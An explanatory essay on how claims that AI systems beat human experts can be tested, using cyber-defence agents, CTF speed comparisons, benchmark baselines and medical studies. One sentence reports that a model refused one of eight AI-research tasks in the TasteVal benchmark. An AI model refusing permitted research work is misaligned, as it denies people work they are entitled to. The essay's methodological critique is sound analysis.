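# Testing claims that automated systems reason beyond human experts and produce new knowledge

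## What does it mean to surpass experts and produce knowledge?

An automated system surpasses human experts when it gets better results than they do at the work they are trained for. The best-known cases come from games, where DeepMind's programs beat expert players at Go and the strategy game StarCraft. Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024), in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, give those wins as a reason to try the same methods on the defence of computer networks. Developers now make similar claims about medicine, forecasting, mathematics and cyber security, and often add that the system reasons better than the experts or has discovered something nobody knew. Those are separate claims, and good evidence for one may not establish the others.

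### Three claims

An outperformance claim is true if the system does better than a stated group of experts on a stated set of tasks. A reasoning claim is about how the system gets its results. It is true only if the system draws better inferences from the information it has, and does not win just by being faster, remembering more or exploiting a shortcut. A knowledge claim is true if the system has come up with something true and justified that was not known before. "Justified" is used loosely here, because philosophers disagree about what it requires.

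A system can outperform experts without reasoning better than they do. For example, a formula can predict which patients will relapse by multiplying a few items in each patient's file by fixed weights and adding the results. Simple formulas like this have sometimes predicted better than clinicians, but hardly anyone would conclude that they reason better. Their only advantage might be that they always give the same answer for the same file.

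A better reasoner can also be less accurate if they have less information. A doctor diagnosing patients by telephone may reason better than a colleague at the bedside and still be wrong more often, because the colleague can see signs such as a rash.

Suppose a chess engine beats every grandmaster, but its games are stored on a server and nobody reads them. The engine clearly outperforms human experts, yet it has added nothing to the literature on chess. Whether it reasons better than a grandmaster is arguable, because examining far more positions than a person could might count as inference or only as speed.

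For knowledge without general superiority there is a real case, the Robbins problem. It concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Read + as "or" and n as "not", and take for granted that the order and grouping of terms joined by + make no difference. Adding one more equation, Huntington's, then yields the whole of Boolean algebra:

n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x

Herbert Robbins conjectured that a simpler equation would do the same job:

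n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Both equations are true in ordinary logic, as a truth table will confirm. It is harder to determine whether everything else follows from the second one. According to the University of New Mexico's account, Robbins and Huntington could not find a proof, and the logician Alfred Tarski later worked on the problem with his students. In October 1996, William McCune used an automated reasoning program to prove that Robbins was right. The proof was fairly short, and people could check it by hand.

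That is about as clear as a claim to new knowledge gets, and accepting it did not require believing that the program was a better mathematician than Tarski. The program did not pose the question, and it did only part of the work. Veroff (2002) notes in *Robbins Algebra* that the program proved a condition that earlier work had already shown to be sufficient to answer it.

### The terms of a comparison

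A comparison with experts always tests a decision system, meaning a model together with the tools, instructions and computing power it uses to choose actions or give answers. A language model with a calculator and an hour to work is a different system from the same model answering immediately, so a result for one does not carry over to the other.

The comparison also needs a task distribution, which is the range of cases and how often each kind occurs. The distribution can determine which side scores higher. In an invented example, a system correctly diagnoses 95% of common cases and 40% of rare ones, while doctors correctly diagnose 90% and 70%. If one case in ten is rare, the system gets 89.5% right overall and the doctors 88%. If three in ten are rare, as they might be in a specialist hospital, the system gets 78.5% right and the doctors 84%. The claim that the system is better than doctors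 is therefore true for the first mix of cases but not the second, even though neither side's accuracy on each kind of case has changed.

The expert baseline is the measured performance of human experts on those tasks. *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) had 80 people defend a small simulated network against an automated attacker. They were software and IT workers recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. This group suits a study of how people adapt over repeated rounds, but beating them would not show that a program could beat security experts.

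Finally, ground truth is the correct answer or real outcome used to score a decision. In chess it is the result of the game, and in the relapse example it is whether the patient relapsed. When the only ground truth available is the experts' own opinion, the system can at most agree with them, so scoring cannot show that it is better.

### Cyber defence for a stranger

Computers on a network keep logs of much of what happens on them, such as who logged in, which machine contacted which, and what software someone installed. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls any such observable occurrence an event. An incident is a much rarer occurrence that endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks, or threatens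 to break, the law or the organisation's security rules.

A defender must first distinguish attacks from legitimate activity, which is difficult because an administrator working late and a thief using the administrator's password can leave the same line in a log. There are far too many suspicious events for people to read, so software filters the logs and sends alerts to analysts in a security operations centre. Most of these alerts are false alarms.

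After an alert, the defender can isolate the machine from the rest of the network, patch the flaw that let the attacker in, restore the machine from a clean copy, or wait and keep watching. Patching does not necessarily remove an attacker who is already inside. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) points out that isolating or restoring a machine is disruptive whether or not an attacker was on it, since people were probably using it for their work.

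Nelson and colleagues describe response teams that steer an attacker into a closed-off environment to watch and gather evidence. They warn that waiting in this way can be dangerous, because the attacker may gain further access or break into other systems in the meantime.

Attacks also follow a standard outline. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a catalogue of attack techniques called ATT&CK, which sorts them under fifteen aims. In a typical intrusion, the attacker gathers information about the target, gets into one machine, runs malicious code there and sets up lasting access. The attacker then gains higher permissions and steals passwords, before surveying the network and moving from machine to machine. Finally, the attacker copies data out, or damages or shuts down the intended target. Throughout, the attacker tries to blend in with normal activity and may disable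 detection tools. The signs of an attack may become more obvious in its later stages, as Nelson and colleagues note, but by then the damage may be much larger, so a defender who wants to act early has to rely on weak evidence.

Organisations rehearse attack and defence. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* defines a red team as a group authorised to imitate an attacker against the organisation's own defences. The blue team defends, typically over a long period and in realistic conditions.

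Capture-the-flag contests (CTFs) are more like sport. In the most common format, the organisers hide a secret string, the flag, in a program or website that they have deliberately made vulnerable, and contestants prove they have solved the challenge by producing the string. In another format, each team defends its own systems while trying to steal flags from the others. Success in the first format shows skill at breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems, which is quite different from protecting a working company.

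A cyber range is a network for practising attack and defence. *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds. A simulated network is code that tracks the state of each imaginary machine and updates it when somebody acts. An emulated network consists of virtual machines, which are whole computers imitated in software. A simulated network runs much faster but is less realistic.

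### An automated network defender

A company might hand its night shift to an automated network defender. This decision system consists of a model that reads the alerts, software that lets it act on the company's machines, instructions about the company's priorities, and a budget of computing power. At each step, it picks a machine and decides whether to isolate, patch or restore it, or leave it alone.

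Defenders of roughly this kind exist in research simulators, above all in a series of public contests called the CAGE challenges. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes the second challenge's network as 13 machines in three parts. The attacker starts among the ordinary users' machines and must get through the enterprise section to reach an operational target. The defender has six kinds of action: sleep (do nothing), monitor, analyse, remove, restore, and decoy (set up a fake service as bait). Counting every variant and target, it has 145 possible moves. According to *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025), only restoring carries a penalty in itself, because it disrupts the machine as well as removing the attacker.

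The fourth challenge adds a team of defenders and a population of simulated users trying to work. The defenders lose points when the users cannot reach what they need, and *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) notes that the defenders' own blocking and restoring can be the cause. A defender that shut everything down would be safe from attack but would score terribly. Because of these penalties, scores are negative, and the two programs that researchers use as reference points have published averages of −193.68 and −129.53 per episode. These averages rank one program above the other, but without an expert baseline they don't show how a human analyst would have done.

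On real networks, companies already automate some responses with playbooks, which are fixed rules that isolate or reload a machine when a known warning sign appears. But Rice and colleagues know of no defender in live use that learned its responses through reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that most of this research relies on.

The claim that the night-shift defender outperforms experts might mean that, over a year's mix of attacks and false alarms, it loses less data and fewer working hours than experienced analysts would. Whether it does better also depends on what the company wants. Oesch and colleagues contrast payment-card systems, where secrecy comes first, with a site like Wikipedia, which may put staying online ahead of removing the attacker. The same defender could be the better choice for a payment-card system but the worse one for a site like Wikipedia.

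The claim that the defender reasons better than the analysts would mean that, from the same alerts, it more accurately works out where the intruder is and where the intruder is heading. Smaller losses do not establish this, since the defender may simply act within a second while the analysts need twenty minutes. The claim that it produces new knowledge would require a different result, such as finding a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to those who maintain the software) or a defensive tactic that works and that no one had described.

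In a simulator, the ground truth is available because the program records which machines the attacker controls. A live network has no such record, so a period with an undetected intruder can look exactly like one with no intruder.

### "Cybersecurity superintelligence"

Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious claim in this field in *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*. Most of them work at Alias Robotics, which develops the security software they describe. They define cybersecurity superintelligence as "artificial intelligence exceeding the best human capability in both speed and strategic reasoning". This definition combines a reasoning claim, about strategy, with an outperformance claim, about speed. The outperformance claim is narrow because time is only one way of scoring a result.

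Their introduction gives a second definition, a threshold at which machine intelligence "surpasses the best humans across virtually all cyber disciplines", and also across industries and under real-world constraints. This definition only measures performance against humans. It compares the system with the best humans rather than typical professionals, on a range of tasks that they say no human could fully cover. Neither definition requires new knowledge, so a system could meet both without ever finding a flaw or a technique that was new to the profession.

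The evidence for speed comes mainly from CAI, their 2025 system, which they compared with human participants on 54 CTF challenges. Measured by the sum of average completion times, CAI was about 11 times faster. It was 938 times faster at forensics, but the humans were faster in two of the seven categories, cryptography and "pwn" (taking control of a program by exploiting its flaws). Results also varied with difficulty. Two thirds of all the human time went on challenges labelled "Very Easy", where CAI was about 800 times faster, while the humans were faster on those labelled "Hard" and "Insane". CAI's overall lead therefore depended on the mix of challenges, and the humans would have been faster in a contest made up only of the hardest ones.

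Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues state that CAI matched or exceeded human speed but not human strategic reasoning. Their remedy is a newer system, G-CTR, which maps the possible attack routes, uses game theory to calculate the best strategies for attacker and defender, and gives the language model a summary as guidance. In 44 penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) on a cyber range, this guidance raised the success rate from 20.0% to 42.9%. The improvement shows why people making such claims have to name the whole decision system and not just the model. In attack-and-defence contests, the best version beat an unguided language model by two to one.

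The paper concludes from these results that such systems reason better than people, but both comparisons were against another automated system. The results are decent evidence that the guidance helps a language model. Supporting the claim about humans would require testing security experts on the same range with the same information.

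## How can "better than experts" be stated so that it can be tested?

To test whether a system is better than experts, whoever makes the claim has to turn it into an inequality, such as:

(average of S(t) over the task distribution) − H > m

Here t is a task and S(t) is the system's expected score on it. H is a single number that summarizes the experts' performance on the same tasks, and m is the margin the system must win by. If m is zero, any lead is enough.

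Filling in the formula means choosing the system, the tasks, the experts, the resources each side may use, the scoring method, and the margin. Most of these have several reasonable options. In the earlier medical example, the winner depended on the mix of common and rare cases, and the other choices can matter just as much. Developers should make these choices before they see any results, because afterwards they can often find a version of the claim that happens to be true.

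### Which expert?

Suppose three experts and a system attempt four kinds of task, all equally common. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeed.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Expert B | 50 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Expert C | 40 | 40 | 90 | 50 | 55 |
| Best expert on each task | 90 | 90 | 90 | 60 | 82.5 |
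| System | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The system beats the average expert, who succeeds 58.3% of the time. It also beats the best individual expert overall, since no expert averages more than 60%. But it clearly loses when compared with the best expert on each task.

The score for the best individual is the highest of the experts' average scores, while the score for the best on each task is the average of the highest scores on each task. Both are calculated from the same numbers, but the second is never lower than the first, and it is much higher when the experts specialise, as they do here.

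The right summary of expert performance depends on how the claim will be used. A company that gives work to whichever analyst is free should compare the system with the average analyst. If it is choosing between the system and one particular hire, the best individual analyst is a more relevant comparison. A hospital that refers patients to specialists already has something close to the best expert for each case, so a system that beats its average doctor could still make its patients worse off.

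Teams are harder to summarise, because a team's score depends on how its members work together. The following figures assume that the three experts fail independently. If they vote on yes-or-no questions, the majority is right 62.5% of the time, and the system still scores higher. If they pass each task to the right specialist, they score 82.5%. If all three try every task and one success is enough, as in a CTF, they succeed about 95% of the time. In that case the system should arguably get three attempts too, and if its failures were also independent, it would succeed about 97% of the time.

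Using the best expert on each task also creates a statistical problem. If researchers give each expert one attempt and keep the best result, they reward luck as well as skill. Three experts who each succeed half the time on every task would seem, by this method, to succeed 87.5% of the time.

### Percentiles

Another option is to measure what share of people the system beats. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) grades systems by performance and, separately, by how wide a range of tasks they cover. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can handle most kinds of intellectual work. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th and a Virtuoso system the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. *Towards Building Specialized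 Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scheme. In its examples, the chess program Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo count as Virtuoso within their narrow tasks, while no general system had reached even the Competent grade at the time.

Percentiles depend on who is in the group. Suppose a thousand people know how to run a company network, and fifty of them are professional security analysts, all better at defence than the other 950. The 90th percentile is then roughly the level of the hundredth-best person, so a system could reach the Expert grade without beating any of the professionals.

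Other definitions compare systems with different groups of people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI by the median human on most cognitive tasks and equates this with the Competent grade, although that grade uses the median skilled adult, who could be much better than the median human at something like reading network logs. The paper reserves "artificial superintelligence" for systems that are superhuman at virtually everything, which rules out AlphaGo. A system could meet either definition of AGI and still be worse than most experts at their own work.

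### How large a margin?

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) compares systems with groups of experts and gives a formula for the margin. For each family of tasks, it divides the average difference between the two sides' scores by the standard error of that difference:

z = D / (s / √n)

D is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences (how much they vary from task to task), and n is the number of tasks. The system surpasses the experts in a family if z reaches a threshold, such as 2. To count as superintelligent, the system must surpass the experts in every family and meet other conditions.

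This threshold guards against a lucky result, but it doesn't ensure that the lead is big enough to matter. Suppose a system leads by one percentage point on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Then z is 0.5 after 100 tasks and 2 after 1,600, although the system has not improved. A claim therefore also needs a minimum lead, which should be based on practical considerations such as how many break-ins the system must prevent to pay for itself. The definition also allows the best automated system to stand in for the experts, so a system could pass without being compared with a person.

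### A system that never loses

Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, sets a much stricter condition. Two players play a game and swap roles, so that neither keeps an advantage such as moving first. One player outperforms the other if their expected payoff is strictly higher however often they repeat the contest. A general system counts as superhuman only if it outperforms a representative human in at least one game, the human does not outperform it in any game, and experts would not judge its play below average in any game.

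Ismail then proves that no such system can exist if the human can read the system's source code and responds to it as well as possible, and the system cannot copy the human's mind to predict what they will do. The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. Continuing makes the total payoff grow, but stopping at the right moment gives a player the larger share. If both players reason backwards from the last move, whoever goes first should stop immediately. But in experiments, people usually continue for a while and earn more by doing so. A program that nearly always stops immediately would therefore earn less than average. If it continues often enough to avoid this, a human who has read its code can predict its behavior and time their own stop to earn more than it does.

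The proof assumes that the human can read the program's code. Without that assumption, Ismail accepts that a superhuman system might exist. The definition also compares the two players' payoffs with each other, which has an odd consequence. A program that continued almost to the end could earn far more than most people do in this game, yet the human would still outperform it by earning slightly more. Comparing payoffs this way makes sense in chess, where one side's win is the other's loss, but it is less clearly the right measure in a game where both players can gain. The journal version, *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence* (Ismail, 2024), argues that a general AI should be superhuman in games of this kind too.

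Requiring that a system never lose to experts is too strict for most claims that it is better than they are. An automated network defender that halved a company's losses would fail this test if analysts did better against one unusual attack. The requirement is more reasonable for a claim that a system surpasses people at everything.

### Naming the system

A claim that a system is better than experts needs to define the system as carefully as it defines the experts. That includes its scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way of working, because changing the scaffold can greatly change the score. For example, a model might solve 60% of a set of puzzles with a standard scaffold and 95% with one that its developer built for it.

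The lower figure is the right one for comparing the model with others that used the standard scaffold, while the higher figure is evidence of what the model can do with software better suited to it. Reporting only that the model scored 95% leaves out the software used with it.

CAI, the security software from the superintelligence paper, is also more than one system. The original report, *CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), describes a test of seven language models on 23 challenges with the same simple scaffold. The best model solved 19 and the weakest solved 8. For the comparison with humans on 54 challenges, the researchers selected the best-performing combination of model and agent design for each challenge.

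This gives the system the same advantage that the best-on-each-task summary gives the experts. If three versions of a program had the same scores as Experts A, B and C, this method would give the program 82.5%, though no version averages more than 60%. A user has to pick a version before knowing which will do best, and might get much worse results. People also gave CAI feedback in some runs, so the system in those runs included a human.

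### Where "11 times faster" comes from

The human times in that comparison are even harder to interpret. The original report calls them averages in its tables, but its description of the method gives them as the best human's time on each challenge. For the 29 of 54 challenges that came from Hack The Box, a hacking practice platform, the human time is the "First Blood" time, set by the first person or team to solve the challenge.

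The first person to finish a task is not necessarily the fastest worker, because nobody may try an easy puzzle for days. First Blood times can therefore be a less demanding baseline than the fastest human's working time, which would normally be very hard to beat. SpookyPass, a reverse-engineering challenge labelled "Very Easy", has a First Blood time of more than four days, compared with 19 seconds for CAI. Two "Very Easy" forensics challenges have First Blood times of about 55 hours, which differ by exactly one minute. The fastest hacker on the platform is very unlikely to have needed two days of work for either. These times probably reflect mostly how long the puzzles went unsolved.

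Adding up the times by difficulty gives the following totals.

| Difficulty | CAI (seconds) | Humans (seconds) | Human time ÷ CAI time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very Easy | 1,067 | 852,765 | 799 |
| Medium | 29,821 | 353,704 | 11.9 |
| Easy, Hard and Insane | 81,618 | 71,599 | 0.88 |
| All | 112,506 | 1,278,068 | 11.4 |

On the Easy, Hard and Insane challenges together, CAI took about 14% longer than the humans. Its overall lead comes from very few challenges in the other two rows. SpookyPass and the two forensics puzzles account for 816,120 seconds, or 64% of the total human time. Without them, CAI is about 4 times faster overall instead of 11. The robotics category adds another 302,400 seconds of human time, which is exactly three and a half days, so it looks more like an estimate than a measurement. Without that category as well, CAI is only 1.4 times faster.

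The headline figure of 3,600 is even weaker. In 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported that CAI was up to 3,600 times faster "in specific tasks", and the nearest ratio in their results is 3,558, for one of the two forensics puzzles. The abstract of their 2026 paper describes CAI as "operating 3,600× faster than humans" without mentioning specific tasks, though the introduction includes the qualification. The claim that CAI is 156 times cheaper than people is also weak, because it is based on pricing every hour of human time at €45, including hours when probably no one was working.

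The 2025 report includes a better comparison, which uses Hack The Box's "machines", whole computers that contestants take over in several steps. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues consider these a more realistic test than the single puzzles because people compete much harder on them. CAI beat the First Blood time on one machine out of 11 and needed 27 hours in total, compared with 16 for the humans.

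They add that CAI could attack all 11 machines at once and finish within 6 hours, faster than the humans' 16. This comparison lets only CAI work in parallel. The 16 hours are the sum of First Blood times on separate machines, which different teams could also have attacked at the same time. The longest of these times is 6 hours 16 minutes and CAI's longest is 5 hours 56 minutes, so if both sides worked in parallel, CAI would finish only 20 minutes sooner.

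Time limits also affect the comparison. In a 2025 contest with 8,129 teams, CAI was in 22nd place within the first three hours. Its operators then switched it off, and it finished 859th. The early rank is above the 99th percentile and the final one is just below the 90th. Neither is a good estimate of how CAI would have done over the whole contest, because the early rank leaves out the slower teams' later work and the final rank includes hours when CAI wasn't running.

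### What a broad claim needs

An accurate average or total can hide how narrow a lead is. Oh (2026) discusses this problem in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*. AI researchers call a model "state of the art" when it has the best average score on a benchmark, but readers may assume that its lead is also clear, holds on most tasks, and does not depend on a few favourable results. Oh proposes a simple check for each assumption.

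Oh checks for a clear lead with the effect size D / s, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, which should be more than 0.2. This is the earlier z without the √n, so running more tasks does not inflate it. The model should also win on more than 60% of tasks. Finally, the breakdown point, the share of tasks someone would have to remove to reverse the ranking, should be above 20%. Oh acknowledges that these thresholds are partly conventional, and they are lenient by the standards of earlier work.

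Oh applied the checks to pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards. In more than half of the pairs, the model with the better average failed at least one check. The failure rate ranged from 39% on MMLU, a test of language models in 57 subjects, to 75% on a benchmark for predicting how measurements change over time. Adding tasks did not necessarily lower the rate. On MMLU, it was about the same with 7 subjects as with all 57.

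One objection is that users only care about average performance. Oh agrees that averages help people choose a good model, but points out that somebody who wants a chemistry tutor could pick the overall winner and get poor answers about chemistry. Oh says researchers can still publish results that fail the checks, but should describe them in words such as "ranks first on this benchmark" and report win rates and effect sizes.

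Oh compares models only with each other, but the same checks work with an expert baseline in place of the second model. The system in the worked example passes all of them against Expert A. It wins on three of the four tasks, its effect size is 0.46, and reversing the result would require removing two of the tasks.

CAI's results on the 29 Hack The Box tasks are less robust. Its total time is about a ninth of the humans', and the effect size is about 0.3, which is enough. But CAI was faster on only 16 of the 29 tasks, or 55%, and removing four of them would put the humans ahead. On the median task it was 1.5 times faster. These figures support the claim that CAI, using one language model and occasional human help, had a lower total time than the First Blood times on these tasks, but not the general claim that it is faster than the best human hackers.

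## What makes a comparison with experts fair?

A person's score depends on the test as well as on their skill. An analyst may know how to trace an intruder and still fail because the log viewer is unfamiliar or the time is too short. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what someone is able to do, from performance, which is what they do on a given occasion.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, argued that researchers who compare people with machines often overlook the distinction between performance and competence. A difference in scores may come from superficial limits on one side. In his main example, image classification, a program has to pick from a fixed list of labels while a person can answer "a blurry grey pattern", so their answers can differ even if they see the picture in much the same way. Firestone wanted "species-fair"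 comparisons, in which both sides work under equivalent limits.

The conditions experts work under in a test should match the claim, so they should not always be ideal. Suppose a company claims that its automated network defender does better than the company's night-shift analysts. A test against rested analysts in a quiet room would show what the analysts are capable of, but the claim is about tired people with too many alerts. If the company claimed instead that its defender surpasses human skill, the rested analysts would be the right baseline.

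### Superhuman reading scores

Language research gave early evidence that human baselines can be unreliable. By 2023, programs had passed the human scores on several tests of reading and natural language understanding (NLU), and some researchers concluded that machines were superhuman at these tasks. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) examined where the human scores came from. The best programs beat the human baseline on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE.

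On most of the tasks, people and programs did not answer the same questions. Programs took the whole test, while people usually answered a sample of 100 questions, which was 3% of the total for one task. People's pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and for one task nobody had published the rate. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of the gap between people and programs on the $3.60 task, whose workers came from Mechanical Turk.

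The scoring also varied. For most tasks, the researchers combined several people's answers by majority vote, but for one they averaged individual scores. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their average score is 80%, but their majority vote is right 94% of the time. In the first version of SQuAD, a reading test, the researchers treated one worker's answer as the human prediction and marked it against the other workers' answers, so a sensible answer that differed from theirs could lose marks.

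Some of the official answers were wrong. One question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer is "true". A careful reader would be marked wrong, while a program trained on similar questions may match the answer key by learning patterns in it that are unrelated to the passage.

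Most of these faults lower the human score, but majority voting raises it, so it is hard to say which side would have won a fair contest. Newer programs would probably do better than the outdated ones from 2023, but the human baselines would still be flawed.

### What developers should report

Readers can only spot such faults if developers describe how they tested people. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. They say that it would be fairly easy to extend to cyber security. For a human baseline, the standard has these requirements:

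| | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number, qualifications and field of expertise | How the developer recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Results | A suitable summary, such as the average score | A measure of uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the developer motivated people, how long they typically spent on a question, and any problems during the test |

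A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another way to interpret the score. McCaslin and colleagues accept that testing people is sometimes too expensive, legally difficult, or uninformative because models are already far ahead.

The First Blood times from the CAI comparison would not meet even the minimum, because they leave out how long anyone worked. But the standard only covers reporting, so a developer could pay experts $3.60 an hour, disclose it, and still get full credit for that item.

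### A careful baseline

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, took more care than most with the human side of the comparison. They tested how well models plan AI experiments and interpret the results, which researchers call experimental taste. The person or model under test describes each experiment to a separate program, the Coder, which writes the code, runs it and reports back. Everyone uses the same Coder, and it has no information about whether its instructions come from a person or a model. Strong programmers therefore have little advantage over weak ones.

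The benchmark has eight tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data for a language model. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task. Before starting, each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field. People and models then had the same limits of 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip, within 120 hours overall. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, because the human baseline would then have partly reflected the AI's abilities.

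Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline, then compared how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same result. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing and the model 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1.68 on the seven tasks it did not refuse. Its interval ran from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may be better or worse than the baseline. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can be many times higher on one task than on another.

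The two sides had equal computing resources, but an Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average and a human run cost $9,123, mostly in salary. Jaffe and Sherburn think models might do considerably better if their runs had the same budget as the human runs.

The test may also favor the models because each task comes with a quick and reliable score to aim at, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score from two models on four of the tasks, the models' multipliers fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. The experts did not attempt the tasks without the score, and they might have done worse too.

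### Why the best of a few attempts is a biased baseline

Luck can raise a best-on-each-task baseline considerably, even with only two or three attempts. Suppose all the experts are equally skilled and their scores vary randomly around 100, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. The best of two scores will average 105.6, the best of three 108.5 and the best of ten 115.4. A system with the same skill would average 100 and seem worse than the experts. The baseline would also be higher on tasks that more people had attempted, even if the tasks were equally hard.

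In *TasteVal* this bias favors the humans, because Jaffe and Sherburn average each model's multiplier over six runs per task but keep only the best human attempt. Opus 5.5's lead is therefore stronger evidence that it beats a typical expert from this group, but much weaker evidence about the world's best experts, who could be far better than the best of two or three recruits.

The confidence interval may also be too narrow. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate it by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the runs within each task. As they describe it, this method does not account for how the baseline might have differed with another two or three experts.

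One remedy is to give each expert two comparable tasks, choose the best expert by the first score, and count only that expert's second score. In the example above, the chosen expert would average 100 on the second task, because luck on the first does not carry over. If some experts really are better, the baseline will still reflect their skill. This doubles the cost, and two dozen human attempts already cost about $219,000 at $9,123 a run.

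### Doctors against o1

Medicine has larger comparisons. One of them, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), reported six experiments with OpenAI's o1 models. The version published in *Science* in April 2026, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, drops "superhuman" from its title and abstract but still reports that the model outperformed the physician baselines in all experiments.

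The most quoted result comes from five written cases about how to manage a patient. The model o1-preview had a median score of 89%, while doctors using ordinary resources such as internet search had a median of 34%. On six diagnostic cases, the medians were 97% and 74%. The model's estimated lead on these was 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from just below zero to 41, so the lead was not quite statistically significant. The model also did not list significantly more of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which could be disastrous to overlook. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the gains were not robust on these last two tests.

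The doctors' answers in five of the experiments came from earlier studies. In the sixth, two attending (senior) physicians and the model o1 used the records of the same 76 emergency patients in Boston to suggest diagnoses at three points in each patient's visit. Two other physicians then graded the suggestions and could rarely tell which came from a machine. The table shows how many patients' lists included the right diagnosis or one very close to it, calculated from the published percentages.

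| | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| After seeing the emergency doctor | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission to a ward | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

At triage, o1 was ahead of the better physician by nine patients. By admission, its lead was two patients, while the two physicians differed from each other by seven. With a different pair of physicians, o1 could easily have been further ahead at admission, or behind.

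*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter by the blogger allenlimd responding to the *Science* paper, argues that the scoring favours long answers. For one question about a patient with unexplained weight loss, the marking scheme lists 22 items worth 19 points in total and deducts nothing for unnecessary tests, so a model that lists everything can outscore a doctor who orders the few tests that matter. In another experiment, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, and the graders still rated the plan "helpful".

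This is a serious problem for the 89% figure, but it may not explain the whole gap. GPT-4, an older language model that can also write at length, scored only 42% on the same cases. But o1-preview may write longer answers than GPT-4, and different people graded the two models. allenlimd also objects to this use of old results, because graders in different studies may not be equally strict. Brodeur and colleagues could have tested this by having the same people grade the new answers mixed with some of the old ones.

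allenlimd adds that the model's advantage is small or absent where the scoring rewards focused judgement, and cites the six diagnostic cases. That example is less convincing. A 20-point lead with an interval from about zero to 41 is what a small experiment might produce if the model really were much better.

Several scientists in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* praised the design, particularly the blind grading of real emergency cases. But Gustavo Carneiro pointed out that the doctors gave second opinions on paper rather than treating patients. Wei Xing noted that all 76 patients came from one elite hospital, and that the study included no analysis of which patients the model got wrong.

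Brodeur accepts some of this. He told Digital Health Insights that the model and the doctors converge as more information becomes available. In a press release quoted by TechTarget, he warned that a model may get the diagnosis right but also suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient. The *Science* paper calls the emergency experiment a proof of concept, since emergency doctors often must decide where a patient should go and what to do immediately, whatever the diagnosis. It recommends trials in real care.

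### Doctors without their books

Microsoft reported a much larger gap in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a game. The player starts with a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with access to the case file supplies the answers, and generates plausible results for tests that the real doctors never ordered. When the player commits to a diagnosis, another language model judges it. Microsoft's physicians checked a sample of these judgements and mostly agreed with them.

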